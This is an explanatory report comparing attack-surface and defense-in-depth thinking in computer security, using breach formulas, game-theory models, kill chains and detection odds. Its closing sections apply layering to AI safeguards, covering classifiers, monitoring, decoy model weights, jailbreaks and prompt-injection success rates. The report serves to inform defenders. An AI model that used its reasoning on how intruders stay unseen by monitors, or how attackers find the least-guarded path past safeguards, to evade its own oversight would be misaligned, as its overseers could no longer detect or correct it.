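# Attack surface versus defense in depth: who gains when there are more ways to act

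## What the two sayings claim, and how paths and barriers combine

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data from it. Defense in depth means placing several barriers between those points and the attacker's target, so that the attacker can't reach it through a single failure. Most engineers want a small surface and many barriers. Making a system more open, for instance by letting staff log in from home or connecting its software to a supplier's, gives both the attacker and the defender more possible moves, so engineers disagree about the result. Some conclude that the attacker gains, some think that a defender who stacks barriers gains more, and others would rather remove features than guard them.

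Bejtlich (2009), an intrusion-detection specialist, compared the two sayings behind this disagreement in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole enterprise. The intruder's dilemma is that a defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding.

The defender's dilemma is the more familiar saying by far. In its popular form, defenders have to be right every time and attackers only once. In slides for Splunk (2022), a maker of security-monitoring software, David Bianco credited the line to "literally everyone in security". He thinks it leads to bad decisions and demoralizes defenders. Another version of the talk, Picus Security's *Five Lies and a Truth*, gives the reverse, that attackers have to get the entire attack right and defenders need to detect it once.

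Bejtlich's case for the intruder's dilemma is based on the traces intruders leave. Even one compromised machine offers many signs to look for, and the signs multiply as the intruder moves to other machines, so a bigger intrusion is more likely to be noticed. But defenders must be able to see those signs, and security teams often do not control the computers they are supposed to watch. A month later, in his TaoSecurity blog post *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he added that intruders generally cannot stay perfectly hidden forever, but those who leave quickly and take little are harder to catch. He considered this good for defenders too, because such intrusions do less damage.

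The two sayings apply to different stages of an attack, so they do not contradict each other. An attacker who wants only a foothold, meaning first access to some part of a system, may need only one success. An attacker who wants something deeper inside has to keep succeeding. *Force Attacker Perfection* (2011), a post from the security research firm Securosis, argues that the defender's dilemma holds if the attacker only cares about getting in once, but holds less strongly when the defender aims to detect and contain intruders. A Securosis reader replied that even untargeted attacks now combine several steps. Bejtlich, however, wrote that in most places a foothold quickly leads to everything else in the network.

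### Option sets, surfaces and barriers

How far either saying holds depends on each side's option set, the whole range of actions open to it. In chess the rules fix that range. White has exactly twenty possible first moves, and Black can list them all in advance. No such rules limit what people can do to a company network. An attacker may guess a password, telephone the help desk, look for a flaw in a supplier's software or pay an employee. A defender may close an account, split the network into parts, plant a decoy file or pull out a cable. *Rich domain*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if it has too many strategies for anyone to search them all and if its known workings do not allow firm limits on what can happen. The article places the internet far toward the rich end of a scale that begins with tic-tac-toe. A defender's list of the ways into a network therefore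 includes only those that someone has thought of.

Sources disagree about whether attackers have more options than defenders. The O'Reilly table of contents for *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a programming manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft, lists four principles under the defender's dilemma: the defender must guard all points while the attacker picks the weakest, can guard only against known attacks, must always be vigilant, and "must play by the rules" while the attacker can play dirty. In a hostile review of the book, Cohen (2003) quoted the last principle and asked, "what rules are those?" The question is fair, because although defenders answer to laws and budgets, they can also change the system while it is under attack.

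Howard also started the effort to measure the attacker's side. Together with two colleagues, Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, he proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its bugs. A count of known bugs omits the bugs that nobody has found, which may include the one that an attacker uses, and it gives a trivial bug the same weight as a dangerous one. A count of published security warnings ignores how a particular machine is set up. Attack opportunities are features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections, guest accounts and files that anyone may alter. The paper sorts them along three dimensions:

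- targets and enablers: the programs and data that an attacker wants to control, and those that help the attacker reach them;
- channels and protocols: the connections through which the attacker communicates with the system, and the rules for using them;
- access rights: who may do what to each program, file or connection.

More targets, more channels or more generous rights make a larger attack surface. One of the paper's cases shows why a bug count can mislead. An attacker could use either the browser or the mail program to reach a single flaw in the Windows component that displayed web pages. That one bug therefore gave the attacker two paths, where a path is a route from the attacker's starting point to the objective.

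Howard turned the idea into a score for Windows by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights. An open network socket counted 1.0. A background service counted 0.4, with 0.8 more if it ran by default and 0.9 more if it ran with administrator rights. A standard installation of Windows Server 2003 scored far better than earlier versions. Switching on Microsoft's web server raised the score drastically on Windows NT 4.0 but only marginally on Server 2003. Howard and colleagues meant such scores for comparing similar systems, chiefly versions of the same product, and not as absolute grades. Howard chose the weights using his own judgment. When Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights and had to treat all features as equal. They then defined the attack surface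 through a system's methods, channels and data, and weighed the damage an attacker could do with each against the effort required.

Manadhata and Wing also warned that a large attack surface does not imply many flaws, only that an attacker can exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and more damage. The definition now current in American government documents, from the *attack surface* glossary entry of NIST, the federal standards institute, also focuses on opportunity. It covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

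The companion entry, NIST's *defense-in-depth*, describes a strategy of combining people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organization. A barrier, or layer, is anything on a path that can stop, slow or reveal an attacker, such as a password check, a wall between two parts of a network, or an alarm. The usual picture comes from accident research, where the psychologist James Reason compared the safeguards of hospitals and power plants to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, as he noted in *Human error* (2000). Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. The picture fits security imperfectly because it emphasizes randomness over deliberate action, as Perneger (2005) observed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, whereas an attacker looks for the place where the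 holes line up. Even without an attacker, holes line up more often than they would if the slices failed independently, according to *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the American health agency AHRQ.

### The arithmetic of paths and barriers

Surface and depth meet in a short formula from Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper that the industry body published in June 2026 and that grew out of an article by its chief analyst, Mogull (2026), in *Core Collapse*. For a single objective, such as a customer database, it reads:

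P(breach) = 1 − ∏paths (1 − ∏layers b)

In the formula, b is the chance that an attacker gets past one barrier, which can differ from barrier to barrier, and ∏ means "multiply together". ∏layers b is the chance of getting past every barrier on one path, and 1 minus that number is the chance that the path fails. Multiplying those chances of failure across all paths gives the chance that every path fails. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one path works.

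The expression reflects both sayings. Every barrier on a path must fail for the attacker to get through, so each added layer makes the inner product smaller. But the attacker needs only one path, so adding paths makes a breach more likely.

The Alliance calls the model "conceptual rather than predictive" and likens it to the Drake equation, the astronomers' formula for the number of detectable civilizations, whose inputs nobody can measure. The model's percentages are illustrations drawn from practitioners' experience. The model also assumes that success on one path doesn't make success on another easier, though the Alliance acknowledges that real paths share passwords and equipment. The formula can still show which way a change pushes the result, and how strongly.

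Suppose each barrier has a 10% chance of failing. On a path with three barriers, the chance that all of them fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The Alliance calculates the result for 100 such paths, and the other rows below apply the same formula to larger numbers.

| Paths | Barriers on each path | Chance that a given path works | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% | about 9.5% |
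| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | about 9.5% |

Ten times as many paths make an unlikely breach probable, and adding one more barrier to every path reverses the change. When each path has only a small chance of working, the probability of a breach depends almost entirely on the average number of paths that will work, which is the number of paths multiplied by that chance. This average is 0.1 in the top and bottom rows and 1 in the middle row.

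The increase in paths that one barrier can offset depends on how often attackers get past it. A barrier that fails 10% of the time offsets a tenfold increase, while one that fails half the time offsets only a doubling. Three of these weaker barriers fall slightly short of offsetting a tenfold increase, and four are more than enough. A barrier that fails 1% of the time offsets a hundredfold increase. The value of b therefore matters at least as much as the number of layers, but defenders can seldom measure it.

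The formula also assumes that the attacker can try every path without being stopped, although the intruder's dilemma depends on attempts leaving traces. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker then gets about ten attempts on average, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so the overall chance of a breach is about 1%, whether the system has 100 paths or 1,000. This assumption favors the defender. It suits the inside of a well-monitored network better than the open internet, where an attacker who loses one connection can come back on another, and it fails wherever defenders lack the visibility that Bejtlich asked for.

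Leaving detection aside, the table supports a rule of thumb that one more barrier of this quality offsets a tenfold increase in paths, provided that it lies on every path and fails independently of the others. Partial coverage is much less effective. If the fourth barrier covers 900 of the 1,000 paths, the chance of a breach is about 17% instead of 9.5%, and the 100 uncovered paths account for more than half of the risk. If it covers only 500, the chance is about 42%.

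Real paths also differ in strength, which makes gaps in coverage worse. The Alliance compares two routes to the same company data. The direct route is protected by an up-to-date database, a divided network and encryption, with bypass chances of 0.01%, 1% and 0.01%. The other route runs through a developer's own computer, where the bypass chances are 1% for the mail filter, 5% for the protective software and 90% for the stored login details. An attack on the direct route works about once in ten billion tries (the paper prints one in a billion, a multiplication error), and an attack through the developer works about once in 2,200. Practically all of the risk is therefore on the developer's route. Adding a barrier with a 10% bypass chance to the direct route would leave the total risk practically unchanged, while adding it to the developer's route would cut the total to about a tenth.

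The independence of the barriers matters just as much. If whatever defeats the third barrier always defeats the fourth, each of the 1,000 paths is as likely to be breached as it was with three barriers, and the chance of at least one breach stays at 63%.

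## The case that more options help the attacker

The formula for paths and barriers takes the number of paths as given. In real systems, many paths begin with a software bug that nobody has found yet, and whichever side finds it first can choose to fix it or exploit it. People who believe that openness favors attackers argue that attackers find these bugs first even when defenders put in far more work.

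### Bugs and testing hours

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2001) used a numerical example to compare an attacker's search for bugs with a defender's. Suppose Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, the attacker, wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours a year. To keep Paddy out, Brian must find each bug before Paddy does.

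If a system has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find, some bug turns up every thousand hours. Paddy therefore finds about one a year and Brian about 10,000. Brian's 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is about 1%.

Anderson printed different results, 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance, both ten times what his assumptions give. The error makes the defender's position look better than it is, so correcting it strengthens his argument. He gave the right figures in *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter in the second edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), written for the third edition, he changed the inputs, and the 10% now follows from them.

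| Version | Attacker's hours a year | Defender's hours a year | Bugs the attacker finds | Bugs the defender finds | Chance that the defender knows a given one of the attacker's bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, as printed | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 2001 corrected, and 2008 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10% |

In every version the defender, Brian, works 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker, Paddy. That ratio matters less than it seems to, because Brian's chance of knowing Paddy's bug depends on how his own hours compare with the billion hours it takes to find a particular bug. To be 95% sure of having found it, he would need about three billion hours, or 300 years at his 2001 pace. In the 2020 version he must know all ten of Paddy's bugs, and the chance of that is about one in ten billion.

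The numbers are invented, but the calculation also shows what happens when a system grows. If Windows had twice as many bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy would find two a year. Brian would find 20,000, but his chance of knowing any particular one would still be 1%. The number of bugs known only to the attacker grows in proportion to the total, and most of the extra bugs the defender finds are ones this attacker would never have found.

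Anderson attached a condition to this result. There must be enough different flaws "to do statistics", so that different testers find different bugs. He then considered three ways out for the defender:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs about 100 helpers to find one useful bug a year, or a gray market where he can swap information with other subversives, and that is still far less effort than Brian's.
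- One repair may remove many bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working product) might remove them all.
- Engineers may make the part of the system that security depends on so small that they can find all of its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the developers whose applications they want to attract.

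By 2008 he had conceded more about repairs that remove many bugs at once. Real flaws are correlated, he wrote, and if 90% of them are stack overflows that a compiler can trap, they count as a single flaw in the model. He added that the industry had taken many years to more or less fix stack overflows, and that new kinds of flaws keep appearing. The 2020 version adds that defenders can also watch for break-ins and quickly repair whatever attackers have broken. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the supply of flaws runs out in practice.

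Defenders may also find bugs that never get fixed. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would stop reading them, but he also gave a more serious reason. An American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or stay quiet and use it against some 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Its staff get credit for successful operations abroad, while their superiors will probably never hear of foreign attacks on Americans that used the same flaw. Some of the hours counted for the defender may therefore produce no repairs.

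### Many fronts and one prize

Anderson compared defending an information system to defending the Wild West, where outlaws could strike anywhere and lawmen had to protect everything. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, the economists Clark and Konrad (2007) analyzed this kind of conflict as a game in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one.

Before the fight, each side decides how much to spend on each front without seeing the other's plan. The defender's chance of holding a front is the defender's share of everything spent there:

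chance of holding a front = d ÷ (a + d)

Here d is the defender's spending on that front and a is the attacker's. Neither side gets its spending back. The defender wins a prize by holding all the fronts, and the attacker wins a different prize by taking at least one. Each side's average payoff is its prize multiplied by its chance of winning, minus what it spent.

The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side can improve on alone. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta proved in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (2018) that this game has only one equilibrium. If there are n fronts and the defender's prize is worth at least n − 1 times the attacker's, the defender always fights and spends equally on every front. If it is worth less, the defender's average payoff is zero, and the defender sometimes spends nothing anywhere. The attacker attacks every front in both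 cases.

The table applies their formulas to a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40.

| Fronts | Chance that the defender fights | Chance that the attacker wins | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 17% | 139 |
| 2 | 100% | 31% | 93 |
| 4 | 100% | 52% | 32 |
| 6 | 100% | 67% | 0 |
| 11 | 50% | 82% | 0 |
| 51 | 10% | 96% | 0 |

With up to six fronts, the defender outspends the attacker five to one on each and has a five in six chance of holding it. With four fronts, the defender still loses more often than not, because it must hold all four. Defending is worthwhile only while the average number of fronts lost is below one. Each front has a one in six chance of being lost, so the average reaches one at six fronts.

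Clark and Konrad found that a defense advantage on every front doesn't rescue the defender when there are many fronts. If each unit of the defender's spending counted for as much as ten of the attacker's, and the prizes stayed the same, the defender's payoff would reach zero at 51 fronts instead of six. Unless the advantage makes each front certain to hold, some number of fronts will still bring the payoff to zero.

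Giving up can be part of an equilibrium because a partial defense is worth nothing. A defender who protects nine fronts out of ten loses the prize through the tenth and wastes the resources used on the other nine. The defender therefore chooses between defending every front and defending none, and with many fronts both have an average payoff of zero. The defender can't give up every time, though. An attacker who expected no resistance would send only a token force, and a full defense would then take few resources and be worth mounting. So the defender fights just often enough to keep the attacker committing more than a token force, and fights less and less often as the number of fronts grows.

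Kovenock and colleagues also tested the theory on 96 students, who played with four targets and the prizes in the table. Attackers won 51% of the rounds, close to the predicted 52%. When the attacker's prize doubled to 80, theory predicted that defenders would cover every target in 83% of rounds and none in 17%. They did so in 84% and 12%. Attackers, however, departed from the theory by putting tokens on at most one target in more than half of the rounds. The researchers estimate that this earned them less than spreading the tokens would have. Both sides also overspent. The instructions referred only to boxes and participants, so the experiment tests how people respond to the rules of the game, not how skilled intruders or security teams behave.

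Adding fronts helps the attacker in this model only if each new front is another way in. The fronts in this game are side by side, like several doors into one building. If they are in series, like doors along one corridor, the attacker must win all of them and the defender needs to hold only one. The same formulas then apply with the players' roles exchanged. With prizes of 200 and 40, an attacker who faces two doors in a row attacks only 20% of the time and gets through 5% of the time. With four doors in a row, the attacker gets through about 2% of the time, compared with 52% for four doors side by side.

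Most networks have some groups of targets that fall when any one target falls and others that fall only when every target does. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved a game in which the attacker must capture at least one group, and the larger force at each target always wins it. The attacker never attacks more than one group at a time, but picks it at random, so the defender doesn't know where to concentrate. If that group falls only when every target does, the attacker must commit forces to all of them.

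### Searching and covering

Both sides in these games commit their forces before seeing what the other has done. A real attacker can often examine the defender's systems first, and the Cloud Security Alliance centers its case on this in *Core Collapse*. Attackers can choose a small part of an organization's systems to study, while defenders have to account for all of them, including old applications that the business won't retire and links to partners that it can't cut. The Alliance says choosing a target takes almost no effort, because one person with an automated tool can survey thousands of systems in seconds.

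The paper describes the defender's difficulty as a ratio, which it calls coverage density:

coverage density = defensive resources ÷ size of the system

According to the Alliance, security budgets in most organizations grow more slowly than the systems they protect. It bases this on practitioners' experience, not measurements, and accepts that automation could change the trend. If the number of systems at a company grows tenfold and its security budget only threefold, it has 30% as much to spend on each one. Connections between systems grow even faster than the systems do. A hundred machines that can all reach one another form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, so ten times as many machines give an intruder about a hundred times as many possible moves between them.

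Defenders can put their best barriers around the customer database and accept some risk elsewhere. The Alliance agrees that they must do this, but points out that ranking systems by importance doesn't remove any attack paths. Attackers can look for the systems that defenders ranked last. A forgotten storage folder may hold a password that opens the company's login system, and an administrator's neglected computer may connect directly to the machines that run the business.

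Of the Alliance's two routes to a company's data, the one through a developer's computer is far weaker than the direct one. An attacker who picked between them at random would do half as well as one who looked first. If there were 99 strong routes and only one weak one, a random pick would almost always be a strong route, and looking first would improve the odds about a hundredfold. Searching therefore helps the attacker more as the number of routes grows, provided that the attacker can recognize the weak one.

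A larger system is also more likely to contain a weak route. If one route in a hundred is as poorly protected as the developer's, a system with ten routes has about a 10% chance of containing one. With 100 routes the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is above 99%. Many of these routes pass through software that the defender didn't write. A typical business application may depend on hundreds of outside packages, and an attacker who takes over one popular package gains a route into thousands of organizations.

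Attackers used to have to choose between studying a few targets carefully and trying crude methods on many. The Alliance expects AI to weaken that trade-off by making careful study easy enough to repeat across thousands of targets, although attackers must still build and check the tools for it.

Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers for *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND study sponsored by the network-equipment maker Juniper. The officers felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The officers' opinion deserves some weight, but the sample is small, and they generally had no way of knowing whether they were spending enough on security.

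### The fortification principle

Pavlovic (2011) named this view the fortification principle in *Gaming security by obscurity*. The defender has to defend all attack vectors (roughly what this report calls paths), while the attacker needs only one. He traced the principle to an imbalance of information. Cryptographers expect a secure system to withstand any amount of probing by attackers but don't let the system probe them in return, so only the attackers keep learning.

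He illustrated the imbalance with a game in which two players hold territories with borders of equal length and spread equal forces along them. A defender who only reacts does best by shaping the territory into a disk, because a disk encloses the most land for a given length of border. The attacker tries to dent it. Each player can watch any point on a straight line between two points of their own territory, so an attacker who wraps around the disk can see the defender's next move, while the defender learns of the attacker's move only when the border shifts.

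Pavlovic named the principle in order to dispute it. He argues that it applies only to keeping attackers out, and that some eventually get in. The advantage then shifts to the defenders, who need to find only one marker that identifies the intruder, while the intruder must hide every marker. An immune system works in a similar way, sampling foreign cells and looking for telltale chemicals. This is Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma in terms of game theory, and it gives defenders a reason to let a fight continue inside their systems.

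His objection matters because the case for the attacker assumes that one opening leads to the target. In Anderson's example, Paddy gets the list of informers once he finds a bug. In Clark and Konrad's game, a defender who loses one front loses the whole prize. The Alliance counts the barriers along each route, but its argument still depends on at least one route being weak from end to end. Libicki and colleagues observed that in many attacks, particularly those by persistent and well-equipped groups, the intruder first gets onto an ordinary user's computer and then has to move through the network to the target. If a bug provides only that first foothold, Anderson's sum is a count of footholds, and there may be far fewer successful thefts.

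How much smaller depends on where the attacker searches. Suppose Paddy needs a flaw in each of three products, all as buggy as Windows in the example. If he can test copies at home, he needs about 3,000 hours instead of 1,000, and Brian is unlikely to find any of the three flaws in the meantime. The extra barriers hold Paddy back much more if he can test the products only on the army's network, where each failed attempt may give him away.

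## The case that more options help a defender who stacks barriers

An attacker who might get caught has to decide whether an attack is worth attempting. In *The worst truism in information security*, the software engineer Gaynor (2018) argues that defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and exploiting it undetected costs more than the assets behind it are worth. The defender's dilemma, by contrast, treats a system as insecure if it has a single flaw. Every large system has flaws, so by that standard no large system is secure and there is little reason to improve one.

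Gaynor lists four kinds of work that make attacks less profitable without removing any flaws:

- Privilege separation limits what each part of a system can reach, for instance by running risky code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. An attacker who takes over one part gets less, or must find another flaw to go further.
- Asset depreciation lowers the value of what an attacker can steal. A website that stores its passwords in scrambled form loses less when a thief copies the list.
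- Exploit mitigation makes a flaw harder to use, or useless.
- Monitoring and response force an intruder to work stealthily, which takes time and skill, or get caught before reaching the goal.

The table uses invented figures to show how such measures affect an attacker's average profit, which is the chance of success times the value of the prize, minus the cost of the attack.

| Defense | Chance of success | Value of the prize | Cost of the attack | Attacker's average profit |
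|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 50% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Sandbox that requires a second flaw | 50% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Scrambled passwords | 50% | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| Mitigation that halves the chance of success | 25% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Monitoring that catches four in five | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Sandbox and mitigation together | 25% | $100,000 | $40,000 | −$15,000 |

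The sandbox and the mitigation each leave the attack profitable, but together they turn it into a loss. Neither has to be perfect.

The result depends on who is attacking. If the same data is worth $500,000 to a foreign intelligence service, the service makes an average profit of $85,000 against the sandbox and the mitigation together. Gaynor warned that a defender who plans for amateurs will do badly against Russian military intelligence, perhaps despite having carefully calculated that the system was safe. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their mitigations are to bypass, so they should measure this with simulated attacks.

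### The stages of an intrusion

Monitoring gives a defender more chances to stop an attack that has many steps. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defense company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The paper calls this sequence a kill chain, a term from military targeting, where a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The intruder reaches their goal only in the seventh stage, so a defender who blocks any of the first six prevents the harm.

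The paper pairs each stage with six things a defender can do: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. It names tools for about half of the 42 combinations, including at least one way to detect the intruder at every stage. MITRE (2012), a nonprofit research organization, divided a similar chain at the exploit. Defenders who notice something before the exploit can keep the intruder from getting a foothold, and those who notice later can still respond and protect their most important systems.

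Detecting one stage of an attack also helps defenders with the others. If an alarm goes off late in the chain, the earlier stages have succeeded, and analysts can work backward to find what they missed. If they block an attack early, they can study what would have come next. Attackers reuse tools because replacing everything is expensive, so each attempt can make the next one easier to recognize. Even a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, changes only one part of the process.

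Hutchins and colleagues reported that Lockheed Martin stopped three attempts by one group in March 2009. The third used a zero-day, but other parts of it matched the earlier attempts. They concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders" if defenders adapt faster than they do. The company picked these three attempts as an illustration, so they don't show how often this works, and defenders can't find repeated patterns in an attacker who strikes only once.

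Lockheed Martin also caught an intruder after its login check had failed. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes someone who entered the company's network in 2011 with valid login details. Staff noticed the intruder afterward, though they first took the person for a new colleague. The company's director of cybersecurity said, "We almost missed it."

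Like Pavlovic, Bianco limits the defender's dilemma to the moment of entry. Bianco argues in *Five Lies and a Truth* (2021) that defenders who can't recognize a zero-day can still watch for what an intruder does after using it. If they spot one of the intruder's tools and respond quickly, the intruder must work to replace it.

In his Securosis post, Mogull, whose later article led to *Core Collapse*, compared intruders to the thieves in heist films. The thieves have to get past obstacles on the way in, while inside and on the way out, and each monitored barrier is another chance to catch them. He complained that companies used "defense in depth" as an excuse to buy more products, mostly for the outer edge of the network, when they needed barriers inside it. He also admitted that hardly anyone could get alert-collection systems to work properly without spending a fortune.

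### The odds of staying unseen

Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to reach the target, and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one. The intruder has an 80% chance of completing any one step unseen, but only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing all ten unseen. The defenders therefore catch about nine intruders in ten, even though they miss four steps out of five.

| Chance of noticing each step | Unseen after 5 steps | Unseen after 10 steps | Unseen after 20 steps |
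|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 36% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.01% |

In the last row, each step has two separate monitors, each with a 20% chance of noticing. Adding the second monitor helps as much as doubling the number of steps.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, meaning that going unnoticed at one doesn't make the intruder more likely to go unnoticed at the next. If one method of hiding works against all the monitors or none of them, ten steps protect the defender no better than one, and the intruder stays unseen 80% of the time. The figures also assume that an alarm ends the attack. If alarms during the last three steps come too late, the intruder succeeds about 21% of the time.

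A defender may also face many intruders. If ten try separately and each needs ten steps, the chance that at least one stays unseen is about 68%. Lengthening the route to 20 steps lowers that chance to about 11%.

### Barriers that stop and barriers that delay

Barriers can be intended to keep attackers out altogether or to give defenders time to find them. *The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (Lohn, 2019), a paper from the research organization RAND, treats these as two strategies that call for different barriers. A blockade has to stop every attacker at some barrier, so a password's value depends on the chance that an attacker can guess or bypass it. In a delay strategy, the defender expects attackers to get past barriers and tries to expel them before they reach the target, so the password's value depends on how long it holds them up.

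For a blockade, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that a barrier fails, n is the number of barriers and N is the number of attackers. This is the Cloud Security Alliance's formula with attackers in place of paths, so one more barrier that fails 10% of the time offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. Lohn found this encouraging because the number of barriers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attackers.

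In the delay strategy, the attacker keeps breaking barriers while the defender keeps finding and repairing them. Each broken barrier gives the defender another chance to discover the intrusion. The number of broken barriers therefore levels off at

defender's time to find and repair a barrier ÷ attacker's time to find and break one

If the defender takes 30 days to repair a barrier and the attacker takes three to breach one, the number of breached barriers levels off at ten, so 11 barriers are enough on average. The defender can be ten times slower than the attacker and still protect the target, although a sensible defender would add more barriers in case the attacker gets lucky. Ten attackers would require more than 100 barriers. Lohn compared this to whack-a-mole and thought it untenable for organizations with many enemies, unless they can greatly slow attackers and repair barriers quickly.

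Some intruders cover their tracks, so the defender can notice only the step now under way. The chance that such an intruder gets past all the barriers unseen is

e^(−n × t ÷ d)

where t is the time the intruder spends on each barrier and d is the defender's average time to detect an active intruder. With the same three days and 30 days, ten barriers leave the intruder a 37% chance and 20 barriers a 14% chance. The defender can get the same improvement by making each barrier take twice as long to break, or by detecting intruders twice as fast. But speed helps the attacker just as much. An intruder who needs a tenth of the time for each barrier has a 90% chance of getting past ten of them unseen.

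Lohn also argued that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among barriers hurts. Hackers share tools and methods, so a barrier that stops one is more likely to stop the next. This result comes partly from his equations, which multiply by a similarity factor once for every additional attacker or barrier. Most organizations face many more attackers than they have barriers.

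### More material for the defender

The defender of an open system can add monitors, sandboxes, backups and decoys, whereas a chess player can't add pieces to the board. A second monitor can watch the same step in a different way. A backup that the attacker can't reach gives the attacker less to gain from destroying or locking the original, so it is another form of Gaynor's asset depreciation. Sandboxes suit some tasks better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers can stop an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) from posting to the internet or editing files, but not when its job requires it to act directly in the world.

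Decoys make a wide choice of targets dangerous for the attacker. Suppose that 20 of the 100 machines on a network are decoys that raise an alarm when touched. An intruder who can't tell them apart and tries ten different machines has about a 10% chance of avoiding every decoy. The defender gets nearly the same result as in the ten-step example without having to monitor the 80 real machines. In the Alliance's account, the attacker's main advantage is being able to search for a weak route, but on this network each additional machine the intruder tries could set off an alarm. This works only if the intruder can't recognize the decoys.

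Bianco points to deception in answering the old complaint that defenders must play by the rules. He says attackers have needs and habits that defenders are free to exploit. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to set out fake copies of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page. It expected these decoys to detect unauthorized access with high precision. The plan also divides staff access into compartments so that a successful break-in does less damage.

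### Layered safeguards for AI

AI developers have adopted defense in depth largely because none of their safeguards is reliable enough alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with a "unitary model", in which developers look for one extremely dependable safety technique, and expresses doubt that any technique can be that dependable.

Researchers borrowed the idea from older fields. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended the Swiss cheese model, with layers such as information security, anomaly detection and a good safety culture. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) advised developers to spread layers across different parts of a system and different risks, instead of only strengthening the first line of defense. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*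 (2024) also advised against relying on any single line of defense.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) compared AI safeguards with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective. It warned that layering safeguards was unlikely to be enough on its own. The report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) found that developers were adopting the strategy to limit the effect of individual safeguard failures.

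The 2026 edition extends layering to measures outside the AI model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. It describes the strategy as less useful against systemic risks, such as disruption of the labor market. It also reports that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. One chart covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In developers' own results for models released up to August 2025, the success rate within ten attempts had fallen but remained relatively high.

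OpenAI made defense in depth one of its core principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*, citing aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. Some of its layers involve training, such as teaching a model to hold to safety values and resist manipulation. Others are outside the model, including monitoring after release and information security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the principle to a model's whole life, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and blocking safeguards after release. Earlier that year, after incidents during internal use, OpenAI rebuilt one model's safety system around defense in depth.

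Anthropic's October 2024 plan was more specific. It described four layers against the misuse of its models, particularly for weapons of mass destruction:

- access controls suited to each group of users
- classifiers, meaning AI models that check requests and answers as they pass
- slower and more thorough checks afterward
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its restrictions.

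In Lohn's terms, the first two layers are a blockade and the last two are part of a delay strategy. The later layers help only if the misuse takes time, because a developer can't take back an answer that a user has already read. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had both fast and slower classifiers in place. It also let some users work with models whose answers the classifiers don't restrict, which leaves a path with fewer barriers. The 2024 plan relied on vetting such users to compensate.

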